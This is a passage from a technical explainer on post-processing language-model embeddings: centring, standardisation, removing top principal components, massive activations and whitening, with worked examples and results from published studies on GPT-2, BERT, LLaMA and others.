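Shifting every score by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged only in exact arithmetic, because computers round scores, and rounding is more of a problem for large ones. Suppose one of eleven tokens scores 128.5 and the rest score 128. That token's probability should be 0.142, but if the computer rounds its score to 128, the probability drops to 0.091.

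### Which mean to subtract

The softmax argument shows that we should subtract a shared vector, but not that this vector must be the plain mean. Subtracting the vector for "the" from all the others would also remove c, but would give different cosines. Using the mean is a convention, and there are several means to choose from.

Subtracting the mean of the plotted points makes each cosine depend on which other points are in the plot. Without E and F, the mean of the other four example points is (11.5, 3). The cosine between A and D then falls from 1 to 0.06, although their original vectors have not changed, and B becomes A's nearest neighbour with a cosine of 0.87. Subtracting the mean of a large fixed sample avoids this problem and lets a researcher compare plots.

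A corpus mean also differs from a vocabulary mean, because a corpus mean counts common words many times and a vocabulary mean counts every token once. A single outlier 3,000 units long can move the mean of 1,000 vectors by 3 units, which is a reason to leave out the first token of each passage, as Ning and colleagues often did with GPT-2.

If a plot combines hidden states from several layers, subtracting one common mean keeps the differences between the layers' averages, which may produce the most obvious clusters. Subtracting each layer's own mean removes those differences. This suits questions about how words are arranged within a layer, but the plot then can't show how far the average moves from one layer to the next.

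### Negative cosines that centring forces

Centred vectors add up to zero. The squared length of their sum is therefore zero too, and expanding it gives

0 = Σᵢ ‖xᵢ‖² + 2 Σᵢ﹤ⱼ xᵢ · xⱼ.

Centred vectors sum to zero, so the sum of their squared lengths and the dot products of all pairs of different vectors, each counted twice, is also zero. The squared lengths are positive, so the dot products of different vectors must add up to a negative number. If all n centred vectors are equally long, the average cosine between different vectors is exactly −1/(n − 1). This is close to zero for thousands of points, but can be strongly negative for a plot of a few group means.

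After centring, three tight groups of equal size, all equally far apart, have cosines of −0.5 between them, whether those cosines were 0 or 0.99 before. Two tight groups of equal size have a cosine of −1. A researcher who centres the embeddings of cat words and dog words and draws a heatmap will see the two groups in opposite colours, even though the original embeddings may be very similar.

Unequal group sizes make this worse. If one of three equally spaced groups has 80% of the points and the other two have 10% each, the mean lies close to the large group. The large group then has a cosine of −0.81 with each small one, while the small groups have a cosine of 0.32 with each other. The small groups look related only because they are both far from the large one.

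Euclidean distances offer a simple check, since centring doesn't change them. If all three groups are equally far apart, the negative cosines are not evidence of opposite meanings. Another option is to compute the mean over a broader sample containing many kinds of words. The cat and dog words would then probably lie on the same side of the mean, and their cosine would be positive.

### What centring doesn't fix and what it removes

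Centring doesn't change any coordinate's variance. Parupudi found that one coordinate held 41% of the total variance in GPT-2's text embeddings, and it would still hold 41% after centring. Timkey and van Schijndel note that such a coordinate can dominate cosine similarity even if its mean is zero. A high average cosine similarity between random pairs isn't enough to tell whether one coordinate dominates. E5-large has an average of 0.696, but its largest coordinate holds only 0.2% of the variance.

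Centring can also make cosines less stable for points near the mean. Point A lies 10.2 units from the origin but only 2 units from the mean. Moving it by 1 unit can turn its original vector by up to about 6 degrees and its centred vector by up to 30 degrees. A point at the mean has no direction after centring, so its cosines are undefined. Colouring the points by distance from the mean shows which cosines to treat with caution.

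The mean may contain the information a researcher is looking for. If every text in a sample is in French, centring removes whatever the hidden states share because of the language. This helps when plotting topics but not when comparing French with English. Centring the French and English samples separately places both means at the origin, so the two languages could appear to overlap in a shared plot even if the model separates them cleanly. The comparison needs one common mean subtracted from both samples.

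## Dominant coordinates, standardisation and removal of top components

Centring moves a cloud of embeddings but doesn't change how much each coordinate varies. If one coordinate varies far more than the rest, a plot may show little else. For cosine similarity this is easy to check, because the cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate:

cos(x, y) = Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ / (‖x‖ ‖y‖).

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is a sum with one term per coordinate, and each term is that coordinate's contribution. Averaged over random pairs, the contributions add up to the average cosine, so they show which coordinates produce it.

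The six example points have an average cosine of 0.76, to which the first coordinate contributes 0.80 and the second −0.04. The first contributes more because its mean is 10, while the second has a mean of 0. But across the 15 pairs, the first coordinate's contribution only ranges from 0.58 to 0.96, while the second's ranges from −0.29 to 0.42. So the first coordinate makes all the cosines high, but the second has more influence on which pairs look more similar.

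In general, a large mean raises every cosine, while a large variance decides which pairs look similar. A coordinate can have either or both.

### Measurements from 2021

Timkey and van Schijndel introduced this decomposition to find out why random words have such high cosines in transformers. They took hidden states for 85,000 tokens of English Wikipedia from BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, all with 12 layers and 768 coordinates. They sampled 500,000 random pairs in each layer and did the same for word2vec and GloVe.

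| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from the top coordinate | Share from the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 97% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 89% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 95% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| word2vec | 0.130 | 3% | 8% |
| GloVe | 0.104 | 11% | 30% |

In XLNet's last layer, the top coordinate had a mean of 180, while the others averaged −0.084 with a standard deviation of 0.77. That one coordinate supplied over 99% of the expected cosine similarity.

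These shares only explain why the average cosine is high. To see which coordinates make some pairs more similar than others, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top coordinate and correlated the new cosines with the old ones. The squared correlation, r², is the proportion of the variance in the original cosines that the remaining 767 coordinates explain. It was 0.046 in layer 11 of BERT and 0.028 in layer 12 of XLNet, so removing one coordinate almost completely changed which pairs looked similar. In layer 5 of XLNet, the average cosine was much lower and the top coordinate supplied 70% of it, but r² was still 0.90.

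GPT-2's last layer needed more than one removal. The value was 0.82 without the top coordinate and 0.23 without the top three. (The published values for three and five removed coordinates are identical in every transformer layer, so one of those columns is probably a mistake.)

A low r² can come from a large mean in the removed coordinate as well as from high variance. If two vectors have values near 180 in one coordinate, changing one of those values by 1 changes the product by about 180, so a large mean magnifies small differences. Euclidean distance helps to separate the two causes because the mean cancels when one vector is subtracted from the other. Timkey and van Schijndel repeated the test with Euclidean distance, this time removing the coordinates with the highest variance. In BERT's last layer, removing the top coordinate gave an r² of 0.99 for Euclidean distance, compared with 0.21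 for cosine. No single coordinate dominated the distances there, so the low r² for cosine came mainly from a large mean, which centring can fix. In GPT-2's last layer, removing three coordinates reduced the Euclidean r² to 0.33, so centring alone wouldn't be enough.

### What the dominant coordinates respond to

If these coordinates also dominated the models' predictions, a measure that depended on them might be acceptable. Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether they did by setting one coordinate at a time to zero in each of the last four layers. They measured the change in predicted word probabilities as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence over 10,000 predictions.

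In GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the coordinates that dominated the cosine barely changed the predictions. Dominant coordinates often affected predictions more than ordinary ones did, but much less than their share of the cosine would suggest. This mismatch was smaller in BERT.

In all four models, the highest-variance coordinates took distinctive values for the first token of the input, for full stops, or for both. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between the first tokens of two inputs was above 0.99, whatever the words were, compared with 0.623 for tokens in other positions. A cluster in a plot of these hidden states might therefore contain only first tokens.

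### Standardisation and component removal

Standardisation gives every coordinate a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

zᵢ = (xᵢ − mᵢ) / sᵢ,

where mᵢ and sᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of coordinate i over the sample. A coordinate that varied 100 times more than another now varies equally. No information disappears, because anyone who knows the means and standard deviations can reverse the calculation. But standardisation also magnifies coordinates that hardly vary, and if those contain mostly noise, the plot will contain more noise.

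The alternative is to delete the directions in which the cloud varies most. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, proposed this for word embeddings. The method subtracts the mean m, uses PCA to find the D directions of greatest variance, u₁ to u_D, and removes the part of each vector that lies along them:

v′ = (v − m) − Σᵢ (uᵢ · (v − m)) uᵢ.

Their rule of thumb is to remove the top D directions, where D is about one hundredth of the number of coordinates, or 3 for the usual 300. In their data, a word's position along the top two directions was clearly related to its frequency, and they argue that vectors capture meaning better once such common directions are removed.

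The algorithm in the paper differs slightly from the formula above because, after subtracting the mean, it uses the original vector v instead of v − m to compute the part to remove. That leaves every vector with the same constant, −uᵢ · m, along each removed direction uᵢ. Suppose the mean is (180, 0), the top direction is the first axis and v is (185, 2). The formula above gives (0, 2), while the printed version gives (−180, 2), so all the cosines would again be close to 1. This hardly matters if the mean is small or lies in other directions, but hidden states often have a large mean in the coordinates that vary most. *Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) applies the method to hidden states and prints the same version, so anyone who copies the algorithm should check this line.

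Mu and Viswanath compared cosines with human similarity ratings on seven sets of word pairs. The correlations, multiplied by 100, rose by about 1 point on average for word2vec and 2.4 for GloVe. GloVe improved most on rare words, from 46.4 to 52.0, but fell from 77.0 to 74.4 on RG65, although Mu and Viswanath claim consistent gains on all seven sets. RG65 has only 65 pairs, so the drop could be due to chance.

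They also tested whether clustering grouped words by category, which is closer to what a reader does with a plot. They scored this by purity, the percentage of words that end up in a cluster where their own category is the most common one. Removing the top components raised purity for word2vec from 72.0 to 81.7 on one set and from 75.0 to 84.1 on another, but didn't change it for GloVe on either.

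### Comparison with human ratings

Timkey and van Schijndel compared standardisation, component removal and mean subtraction on the hidden states of their four transformers, using ratings of 4,577 word pairs from four datasets. They represented each word by its average hidden state over 200 to 500 sentences, so the results apply most directly to plots of such averages.

| Treatment | What happens to the variance | Where it failed |
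|---|---|---|
| Mean subtraction | unchanged | final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet |
| Standardisation | equal for every coordinate | early layers of BERT |
| Removing the top 7 components | zero along those 7 directions | final layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa |

Standardisation worked best, improving agreement with human ratings in every layer except BERT's early ones. Mean subtraction also helped substantially in most models, but it failed in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three coordinates had such high variance that they still determined the cosines.

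Component removal depended heavily on how many components they removed. In RoBERTa's final layer, removing only the first worked better than removing seven. In GPT-2's final layer, no number of components brought a significant improvement. (Parupudi tested the removal of top directions on nineteen newer text encoders in 2026, in a comparison with rank-based measures.)

Before standardisation, the final layers matched human ratings much less well than the middle ones, and earlier researchers had taken this as a sign that the final layers specialise in predicting words. After standardisation, the later layers matched the ratings as well as the middle ones or better. The later layers already contained the information about word meaning, but a few coordinates had dominated the cosine similarity and obscured it.

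Standardisation can change a result much more in one model than in another. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) measured the overlap between word-level and class-level (part-of-speech) structure in hidden states, with and without standardisation. In a 1.3-billion-parameter BabyLM model, the overlap was 0.0035 with standardisation and 0.0036 without. In Pythia 1.4B, it was 0.0055 with standardisation and about four times as large, 0.0234, without. The two models are similar in size, so a researcher can't predict from size alone whether standardisation will matter.

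### Why standardisation depends on the axes

Standardisation rescales each coordinate separately, so its result depends on the choice of axes. If a cloud has two uncorrelated coordinates with standard deviations of 10 and 1, standardisation makes it equally wide in both directions. Rotating the original cloud by 45 degrees first gives each coordinate a variance of (100 + 1)/2 = 50.5. Standardisation then divides both coordinates by the same number, so the cloud stays ten times as long as it is wide.

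Removing the top component gives the same result in both cases, apart from the rotation. If a rotation Q turns every vector v into Qv, the mean becomes Qm and each principal direction uᵢ becomes Quᵢ. The output is then Qv′, so all its cosines and distances stay the same. (Whitening also avoids this dependence.)

Rotating the residual stream leaves a transformer's outputs unchanged, so two versions of one model could make identical predictions but have different neighbourhoods after standardisation. This is a valid objection in principle, but standardisation works in practice because the directions that need correcting usually lie along single coordinates. There is no obvious reason for this alignment.

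### Why large values line up with the axes

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, investigated why some coordinates have extreme values. In the 200-million-parameter model they used, a typical layer had extreme values in 20 to 60 of its 1,280 coordinates. If training chose the axes at random, a strong feature would instead spread over all d coordinates, with roughly 1/√d of its size in each.

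They measured the effect with kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme values are more common. They computed the kurtosis of each hidden state's coordinates and averaged it over many tokens. The average was far above 3 in the model's own axes but almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. A basis whose axes stand out in this way is called a privileged basis.

LayerNorm was one suspected cause of the extreme values, because it doesn't commute with rotation. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version of RMSNorm that has a single gain for all coordinates and so commutes with rotation. The extreme values remained and were, if anything, slightly more common.

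Rounding errors were another proposed explanation for the extreme values. Elhage and colleagues trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers that read and write it. The model performed as well as one without the rotation. The extreme values disappeared from the residual stream but still appeared in the rotated axes, where the layers stored their weights. When every layer had its own rotation, the extreme values almost vanished. Rounding seems an unlikely explanation, since the model didn't need any particular axes to work well.

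That left the Adam optimiser, which rescales each weight's update separately. Suppose the first gradient for two weights is (4, 1). Plain gradient descent moves the weights along (4, 1), but Adam's first step moves both by the same amount, along (1, 1). If the axes were rotated so that one pointed along the gradient, Adam would move along the gradient too. The blog post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* describes how to test this for a whole network by rotating its parameters, training it and rotating them back. Plain gradient descent gives the same model as without the rotation, but Adam gives a different one.

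Elhage and colleagues tentatively attributed the extreme values in the hidden states to Adam. In later experiments, using a version of Adam that works in rotated axes removed them, which makes the explanation much more convincing.

*MUON+* (2026) reports that Adam and its variant AdamW are still the most common optimisers, but that Muon now trains production systems such as Kimi and GLM. Muon adjusts the gradient of a whole weight matrix at once, in a way that doesn't depend on the axes, so models trained with it might have fewer dominant coordinates.

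There is little evidence so far on whether the choice of optimiser affects dominant coordinates. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared models fine-tuned with Muon and with Adam on eight tasks. Activation kurtosis was lower with Muon on four tasks, slightly lower with Adam on two and about the same on the other two. Fine-tuning starts from a model that already has its dominant coordinates, so a fair test would have to use each optimiser from the beginning of training.

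### Massive activations

Some coordinates are extreme only for a few tokens. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) call a value a massive activation if it exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median size in its hidden state. In LLaMA2-7B, they found at most four in a passage, all in coordinates 1415 and 2533 of the first token and the first full stop or newline. The largest was about 2,600, while the median was 0.2.

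Massive activations differ from coordinates that are large for most tokens, which many papers call outlier dimensions or outlier features. Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none of them held massive activations.

Massive activations interfere with standardisation. Suppose one token in a thousand has the value 2,500 in some coordinate and the others vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation over the whole sample is then about 79. Dividing by 79 removes almost all the variation among the ordinary tokens in that coordinate, while each extreme token still lies 32 standard deviations from the mean. This is another reason to leave such tokens out of the sample.

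Newer models also have dominant coordinates. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, studied seven models from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families. In each model, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first in the input. One or two early blocks created these activations, and blocks near the end cancelled them by adding values of the opposite sign, so they affect plots of middle layers most. In Llama 2 7B, the hidden states of affected tokens also had cosines close to 1 with each other after those early blocks, much like the first tokens that Timkey and van Schijndel found in GPT-2.

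Sun, Canziani and colleagues also trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch to see whether massive activations are necessary. With the usual normalisation before each block, the largest activation was 3,818. Adding a second normalisation after each block reduced it to 520, and two other changes to the normalisation reduced it to 153 and 92. None of these changes made the model worse at predicting text. A future model could therefore easily lack massive activations, and a list of coordinates to remove for one model may be useless for another.

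Dominant coordinates in the broader sense still seem common. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports a handful of coordinates 10 to 100 times larger than the median in every transformer examined. Outside researchers can't check this for the leading commercial models because their hidden states are not public.

### When dominant coordinates carry signal

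A coordinate that distorts a similarity measure may still matter to the model. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero, its average accuracy on five tasks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting the same number of ordinary values to zero did not lower accuracy.

But setting the four massive activations to their average values left the accuracy at 68.94%. The model's accuracy therefore depends on these activations being large, but depends little on how they vary from one text to another. A plot shows differences between points, so removing a value that is nearly the same in every text loses little, even if zeroing that value in the model hurts accuracy.

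Outlier dimensions in the last layer are a stronger reason for caution. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, studied eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its median value was among the most extreme 1% of all values in the layer. Each model had between 4 and 38 such coordinates among several thousand.

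| Model | Outlier coordinates | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy with outliers set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% |
| StableLM-12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% |
| OLMo2-13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% |
| Llama3-8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% |

Accuracy here is how often the model correctly predicted the next token in 50,000 Wikipedia passages. Setting the same number of randomly chosen coordinates to zero changed accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

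In most of the models, the outlier coordinates made common words more likely. When Macocco and colleagues kept only the 36 outlier coordinates of Pythia-12B, the model predicted 195 different tokens instead of 7,504, and chose "the" for about 30% of the passages. The values of many of these coordinates also correlated with the frequency of the word the model was about to predict.

This seems to contradict the finding that dominant coordinates hardly affect GPT-2's predictions, but the experiments differed. Timkey and van Schijndel removed one coordinate at a time from small models, while Macocco and colleagues removed all the outliers together from much larger ones. Such coordinates can also be nearly irrelevant in large models, as in Gemma-9B and OPT-13B.

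Whether to remove frequency information depends on the purpose of the plot. It is mostly a nuisance in a plot of word meanings, and Mu and Viswanath's gains came from removing directions related to it. But if the plot is meant to show what the model is about to predict, frequency is part of what it should show. In that case standardisation is safer than deleting components, because it reduces the weight of the dominant coordinates without discarding them.

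Some researchers treat single coordinates as meaningful units. *Embracing Anisotropy* (Roh, Cho and Kim, 2026) interprets extreme coordinates as tied to particular subject domains. *Bag of Dims* (Nalagatla) claims that individual coordinates of models such as Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B encode meaning in their sign. That claim needs independent confirmation. If it is right, even centring could remove useful information, because it changes the sign of any value between zero and the coordinate's mean.

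A researcher can show both the dominant coordinate and the structure in the other coordinates by standardising the embeddings before making the main plot, then colouring the points by the dominant coordinate's original value. If the colours follow the clusters, that coordinate, or something correlated with it, still separates the points after standardisation. If they don't, a histogram of the original values will show what the main plot leaves out.

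## Whitening: equalising the variance in every direction

Standardisation gives every coordinate the same variance, but the cloud of points can still be stretched along a diagonal. The two coordinates of the six example points tend to rise together, so the cloud has 7.5 times as much variance along its longest direction as across it. Standardisation lowers this ratio only to 5.6, while whitening lowers it to 1.

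### PCA and ZCA whitening

For embeddings x₁ to xₙ with mean m, the covariance matrix is

S = (1/n) · [ (x₁ − m)(x₁ − m)ᵀ + … + (xₙ − m)(xₙ − m)ᵀ ].

It factorises as S = UΛUᵀ, where the columns of U are the principal directions and the diagonal entries of Λ are the variances along them. Whitening has two common forms:

- PCA whitening: z = Λ^(−½) Uᵀ (x − m)
- ZCA whitening: z = U Λ^(−½) Uᵀ (x − m)

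PCA whitening rotates the cloud so that its principal directions become the axes, then divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. ZCA whitening does the same and then rotates the cloud back, so the ZCA vector is U times the PCA vector. Since U is a rotation, both forms give the same norms, cosines and Euclidean distances. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, chose ZCA because it moves the vectors as little as possible, measured by average squared distance. The choice between PCA and ZCA can affect coordinate-rank similarity, which depends on the axes, but not the other measures.

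In both forms, the dot product of two whitened vectors is (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (y − m), and the distance between them is

√( (x − y)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − y) ).

Statisticians call this the Mahalanobis distance. It measures each difference relative to how much the cloud varies in that direction.

| Compared with A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine after centring | 0.894 | 0.514 | 1 | −0.781 | −0.962 |
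| Cosine after whitening | 0.617 | −0.408 | 1 | −0.123 | −0.903 |
| Euclidean distance before whitening | 1.00 | 5.10 | 3.00 | 8.06 | 9.22 |
| Euclidean distance after whitening | 0.50 | 2.31 | 0.95 | 1.66 | 2.27 |

A and D keep a cosine of 1 because they lie in the same direction from the mean, and any linear map that whitens the data keeps two such vectors in a shared direction. But the cosine of A and C changes from 0.51 to −0.41, and C goes from being the third-nearest point to A to being the farthest. The step from A to E runs almost exactly along the cloud's longest direction, where 8 units are less than two standard deviations. Much of the step from A to C runs across the cloud, where the same length spans far more standard deviations.

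### Why invertible linear maps cancel

Suppose someone replaces every embedding x with Mx + b, where M is an invertible matrix and b a fixed vector. Each centred vector becomes M(x − m), and the covariance matrix becomes MSMᵀ. The dot product after whitening is then

(x − m)ᵀ Mᵀ (MSMᵀ)⁻¹ M (y − m) = (x − m)ᵀ Mᵀ M⁻ᵀ S⁻¹ M⁻¹ M (y − m) = (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (y − m).

M and b have both cancelled, so every dot product is the same as before. This means that every norm, cosine and distance is also the same, and the two sets of whitened vectors can differ only by a rotation.

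Whitening is one answer to the argument that rescaling can make cosines arbitrary. It is easier to apply than comparing a recommender's predictions, because it needs only the item vectors. It would also work for two language models with identical next-token probabilities. Under the conditions of Roeder and colleagues' theorem, their final hidden states differ only by an invertible linear map, so whitening each model's hidden states for the same texts would make the cosines agree exactly.

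Whitened vectors no longer show which directions vary most. Yao and colleagues describe the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent concepts as directions, as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same. Whitening treats embeddings as the same if they differ only by an invertible linear map. This suits a recommender trained with the product penalty, because the objective doesn't determine how far each direction is stretched. It is harder to justify for the residual stream, where the architecture allows little more than rotations and the unequal variances are therefore a property of the model. Whitening there needs some other justification, such as better agreement with human judgements.

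### Whitening too few points

Suppose a researcher whitens n linearly independent embeddings using their own mean and covariance matrix S. If each embedding has d coordinates, n is at most d. After centring, the embeddings span only n − 1 directions, so S has no inverse and the researcher must whiten within those directions.

Let X be the matrix whose rows are the n centred vectors, with singular value decomposition X = LTVᵀ. L has n − 1 perpendicular columns of length one, and T holds the n − 1 singular values. Whitening divides out T and removes the rotation V, so the whitened vectors are the rows of √n · L and their dot products are the entries of n · LLᵀ.

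The columns of X add up to zero because of the centring, so the columns of L do too. There are n − 1 of them, enough to span every list of n numbers that adds up to zero. Multiplying a list by LLᵀ therefore just subtracts the list's average from each entry. If J is the matrix of ones, this means that LLᵀ = I − J/n, and

n · LLᵀ = nI − J.

Every whitened vector has squared norm n − 1, and every pair has dot product −1. All cosines are therefore −1/(n − 1) and all distances are √(2n), whatever the original embeddings were, so whitening removes any cluster, circle or line. Lee's 85 prompts, for example, have hidden states with far more than 85 coordinates. Whitening these hidden states on their own covariance would give every pair a cosine of −1/84, about −0.012, provided the 85 vectors are linearly independent.

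The proof requires only that the centred points span n − 1 directions, so it also covers three points in a plane that don't lie on one line, such as the items P, Q and R from the recommender example. Depending on the rescaling, either Q or R was the nearest neighbour of P. Whitening turns every rescaled version into the same equilateral triangle, which leaves Q and R equally far from P.

Using more points than coordinates helps gradually. If the whitened vectors are about equally long, the typical size of a cosine (its root mean square over pairs) is roughly

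√(1/d − 1/n).

With 768 coordinates, the root-mean-square cosine similarity between pairs of whitened vectors is 0.017 for 1,000 points and 0.036 for 100,000, which is about what random directions would give. So a typical pair is nearly perpendicular whatever the vectors represent.

Ono and colleagues found that whitening lowered the average cosine among 2,000 GPT-2 embeddings from 0.997 to 0.001 and raised the standard deviation of the cosines from 0.003 to 0.042. They describe this as restoring meaningful variation between pairs. But cosines between 768-coordinate vectors with random directions would have a standard deviation of 0.036, so the spread alone doesn't show that the variation is meaningful. Any information must lie in which pairs have unusually high or low cosines, and checking that requires a separate test.

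### Noise and shrinkage

Whitening multiplies a vector's component along a direction of variance λ by 1/√λ, so it enlarges the directions with the least variance most. Suppose one direction contains a signal with variance 100, another contains no signal, and both contain noise with variance 0.01. Noise makes up 0.02% of the total variance before whitening and about half of it afterwards.

Whitening also limits how far apart two groups can be. If each group contains half the points, their centres can be at most 2 units apart after whitening, because the variance along the line between them is 1. With 768 coordinates, the typical distance between two points is about 39. Two groups that differ along only one direction therefore almost merge, however clear that difference is. Groups that differ in many directions remain more distinct.

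A common way to limit the damage is shrinkage, which mixes the covariance matrix with a multiple of the identity matrix before inverting it:

S′ = (1 − α) S + α v I.

Here v is the average variance per coordinate. Setting α to 0 gives ordinary whitening, and setting it to 1 centres the points and then scales every coordinate by the same factor. The Ledoit–Wolf estimator, a standard method, chooses α from the data. S′ has an inverse even when there are fewer points than coordinates, and whitening with it no longer leaves all the points equally far apart.

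Ono and colleagues used a simpler version, adding 0.001 to the variance along every principal direction. A direction with a variance of one millionth is then multiplied by about 32 instead of 1,000.

Both methods give up the exact invariance that made whitening attractive. A linear map M changes the covariance matrix from S to MSMᵀ but does not change the added multiple of the identity in the same way, so M no longer cancels unless it is a rotation or, for the formula above, a common scaling. With a fixed constant such as 0.001, even a common scaling matters, because multiplying every embedding by 10 increases the variances a hundredfold and makes the constant almost irrelevant. Ono and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how much their results depend on the constant.

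### Whose covariance to use

The small-sample failure is a strong reason not to compute the covariance from the plotted points alone. Ono and colleagues estimated the covariance once per model from a large reference sample (up to 100,000 Wikipedia sentences for the transformers) and applied the same whitening map to every test word. As with centring, a fixed sample also keeps plots comparable.

For word embeddings there is a further question, because a lookup table holds one vector for "the" and one for "isotropy", although "the" is about a million times more common. Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues (2024), in *Zipfian Whitening*, point out that ordinary whitening counts both words equally, so rare words dominate the mean and covariance. (Zipf's law describes how unevenly word frequencies are distributed.) They weight each word w by its frequency p(w):

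m = Σ p(w) · w, S = Σ p(w) · (w − m)(w − m)ᵀ.

The rest of the method is ordinary PCA whitening. The invariance proof still works because the weighted mean and covariance change in the same way under a linear map.

Yokoi and colleagues tested this on STS-B, a set of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings. The scores are correlations with the ratings, multiplied by 100.

| Treatment | GloVe | word2vec |
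|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2 | 57.0 |
| Centring, all words equal | 45.2 | 55.9 |
| Centring, weighted by frequency | 52.3 | 58.8 |
| Whitening, all words equal | 52.2 | 56.0 |
| Whitening, weighted by frequency | 66.9 | 66.5 |

Frequency weights made a large difference, and whitening without them slightly lowered the word2vec score. But the tests used sentences, so part of the gain may not carry over to a plot of single words. The weighted mean lies close to the common words, so subtracting it shortens their vectors. Rare words then have longer vectors and count for more when a sentence's vectors are added. Plotting single words by cosine discards those lengths. Yokoi and colleagues list word-level tasks as future work.

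They also argue that evenness of variance predicts how well embeddings perform, provided the calculation uses word frequencies. Across their sets of GloVe, word2vec and fastText vectors, the rank correlation between evenness and the STS-B score was 0.90, compared with −0.07 for the average cosine of random pairs. The sets included vectors they had already post-processed. Weighted whitening makes the variance perfectly even by construction, so the correlation partly repeats the finding that weighted whitening scores well.

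Hidden states collected from running text don't need explicit weights, because common words already appear more often in the sample. Yokoi and colleagues tested this by giving every word the same total weight. Whitening BERT's hidden states in the usual way raised its STS-B score from 63.8 to 64.9, while whitening with equal weights lowered it to 60.5.

They also got better scores with word frequencies from the evaluation texts than with those from a general corpus. This suggests using a large reference sample that resembles the texts in the plot. They acknowledge that dividing by very small variances is numerically unstable, and that the vectors of rare words are often far from converged even after long training.

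### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, reach whitening from a different starting point. They represent contrasts such as male to female by differences between unembedding vectors, such as "queen" minus "king". They call two contrasts causally separable if each can change without the other. Male to female and English to French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations, but English to French and English to Russian are not.

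"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" concludes that there is no particular reason for the ordinary dot product to reflect meaning, because the next-token probabilities alone determine the unembedding vectors only up to an invertible linear map and a shared shift. It instead proposes a causal inner product, a measure of the form xᵀMy under which all causally separable contrasts are perpendicular.

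To find M, they add an assumption about words drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary. Knowing that such a word is French should reveal almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. More precisely, if one direction in hidden-state space changes only the language and another changes only the gender, the dot products of a random word's unembedding vector with these two directions should be uncorrelated.

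Suppose there are d mutually separable contrasts, with directions that span the whole space and have length one under M. If G holds these directions as columns and S is the covariance of the unembedding vectors, then

M⁻¹ = GGᵀ and GᵀS⁻¹G = D,

where D is a diagonal matrix with positive entries. The equation for M⁻¹ restates that the directions are perpendicular and have length one. The equation for D follows from the lack of correlation.

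Park and colleagues have no principle for choosing D, so they set it to the identity matrix. This gives M = S⁻¹, which makes the causal inner product the dot product after whitening the unembedding vectors. The approach is meant to remove an arbitrary choice, but it still leaves the d diagonal entries of D to convention. Its assumptions are also demanding, since a model with 4,096 coordinates would need 4,096 contrasts that can all vary independently.

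They tested 27 contrasts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. Most pairs were nearly perpendicular after whitening, but the contrasts between verb forms resembled one another, as did those between languages. In a more direct test, they used S⁻¹ to turn the male-to-female contrast into a vector they could add to the hidden state. After "Long live the", adding a small multiple of this vector made "queen" more likely than "king" without making the capitalised "King" more likely than "king". This supports the link they draw between hidden states and unembedding vectors, since a wrong M would probably have changed other properties of the word.

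Weighting words equally conflicts with Yokoi and colleagues' advice. Park and colleagues defend it by arguing that separable concepts may be correlated in ordinary text, for instance if French texts were more often about men. The two groups have different aims, and neither group's results show which weighting is better for plotting unembedding vectors.

### Do random concepts look the same?

Park, Choe and colleagues extended the approach to categories such as animal and mammal in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024). They whitened the unembedding vectors of Gemma-2B and estimated one vector for each of 593 noun categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. Their theory predicts that the vector for a category, such as animal, is perpendicular to the step from that category to a subcategory, such as mammal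 minus animal. The measured cosines were close to 0, as predicted.

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues object that this pattern appears almost everywhere after whitening. They ran the same code on five nonsense categories, one of which included "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", and found much the same geometry. They also found it when they replaced the trained unembedding vectors with random ones. Words for joy looked perpendicular to sadness, though they had expected negative values.

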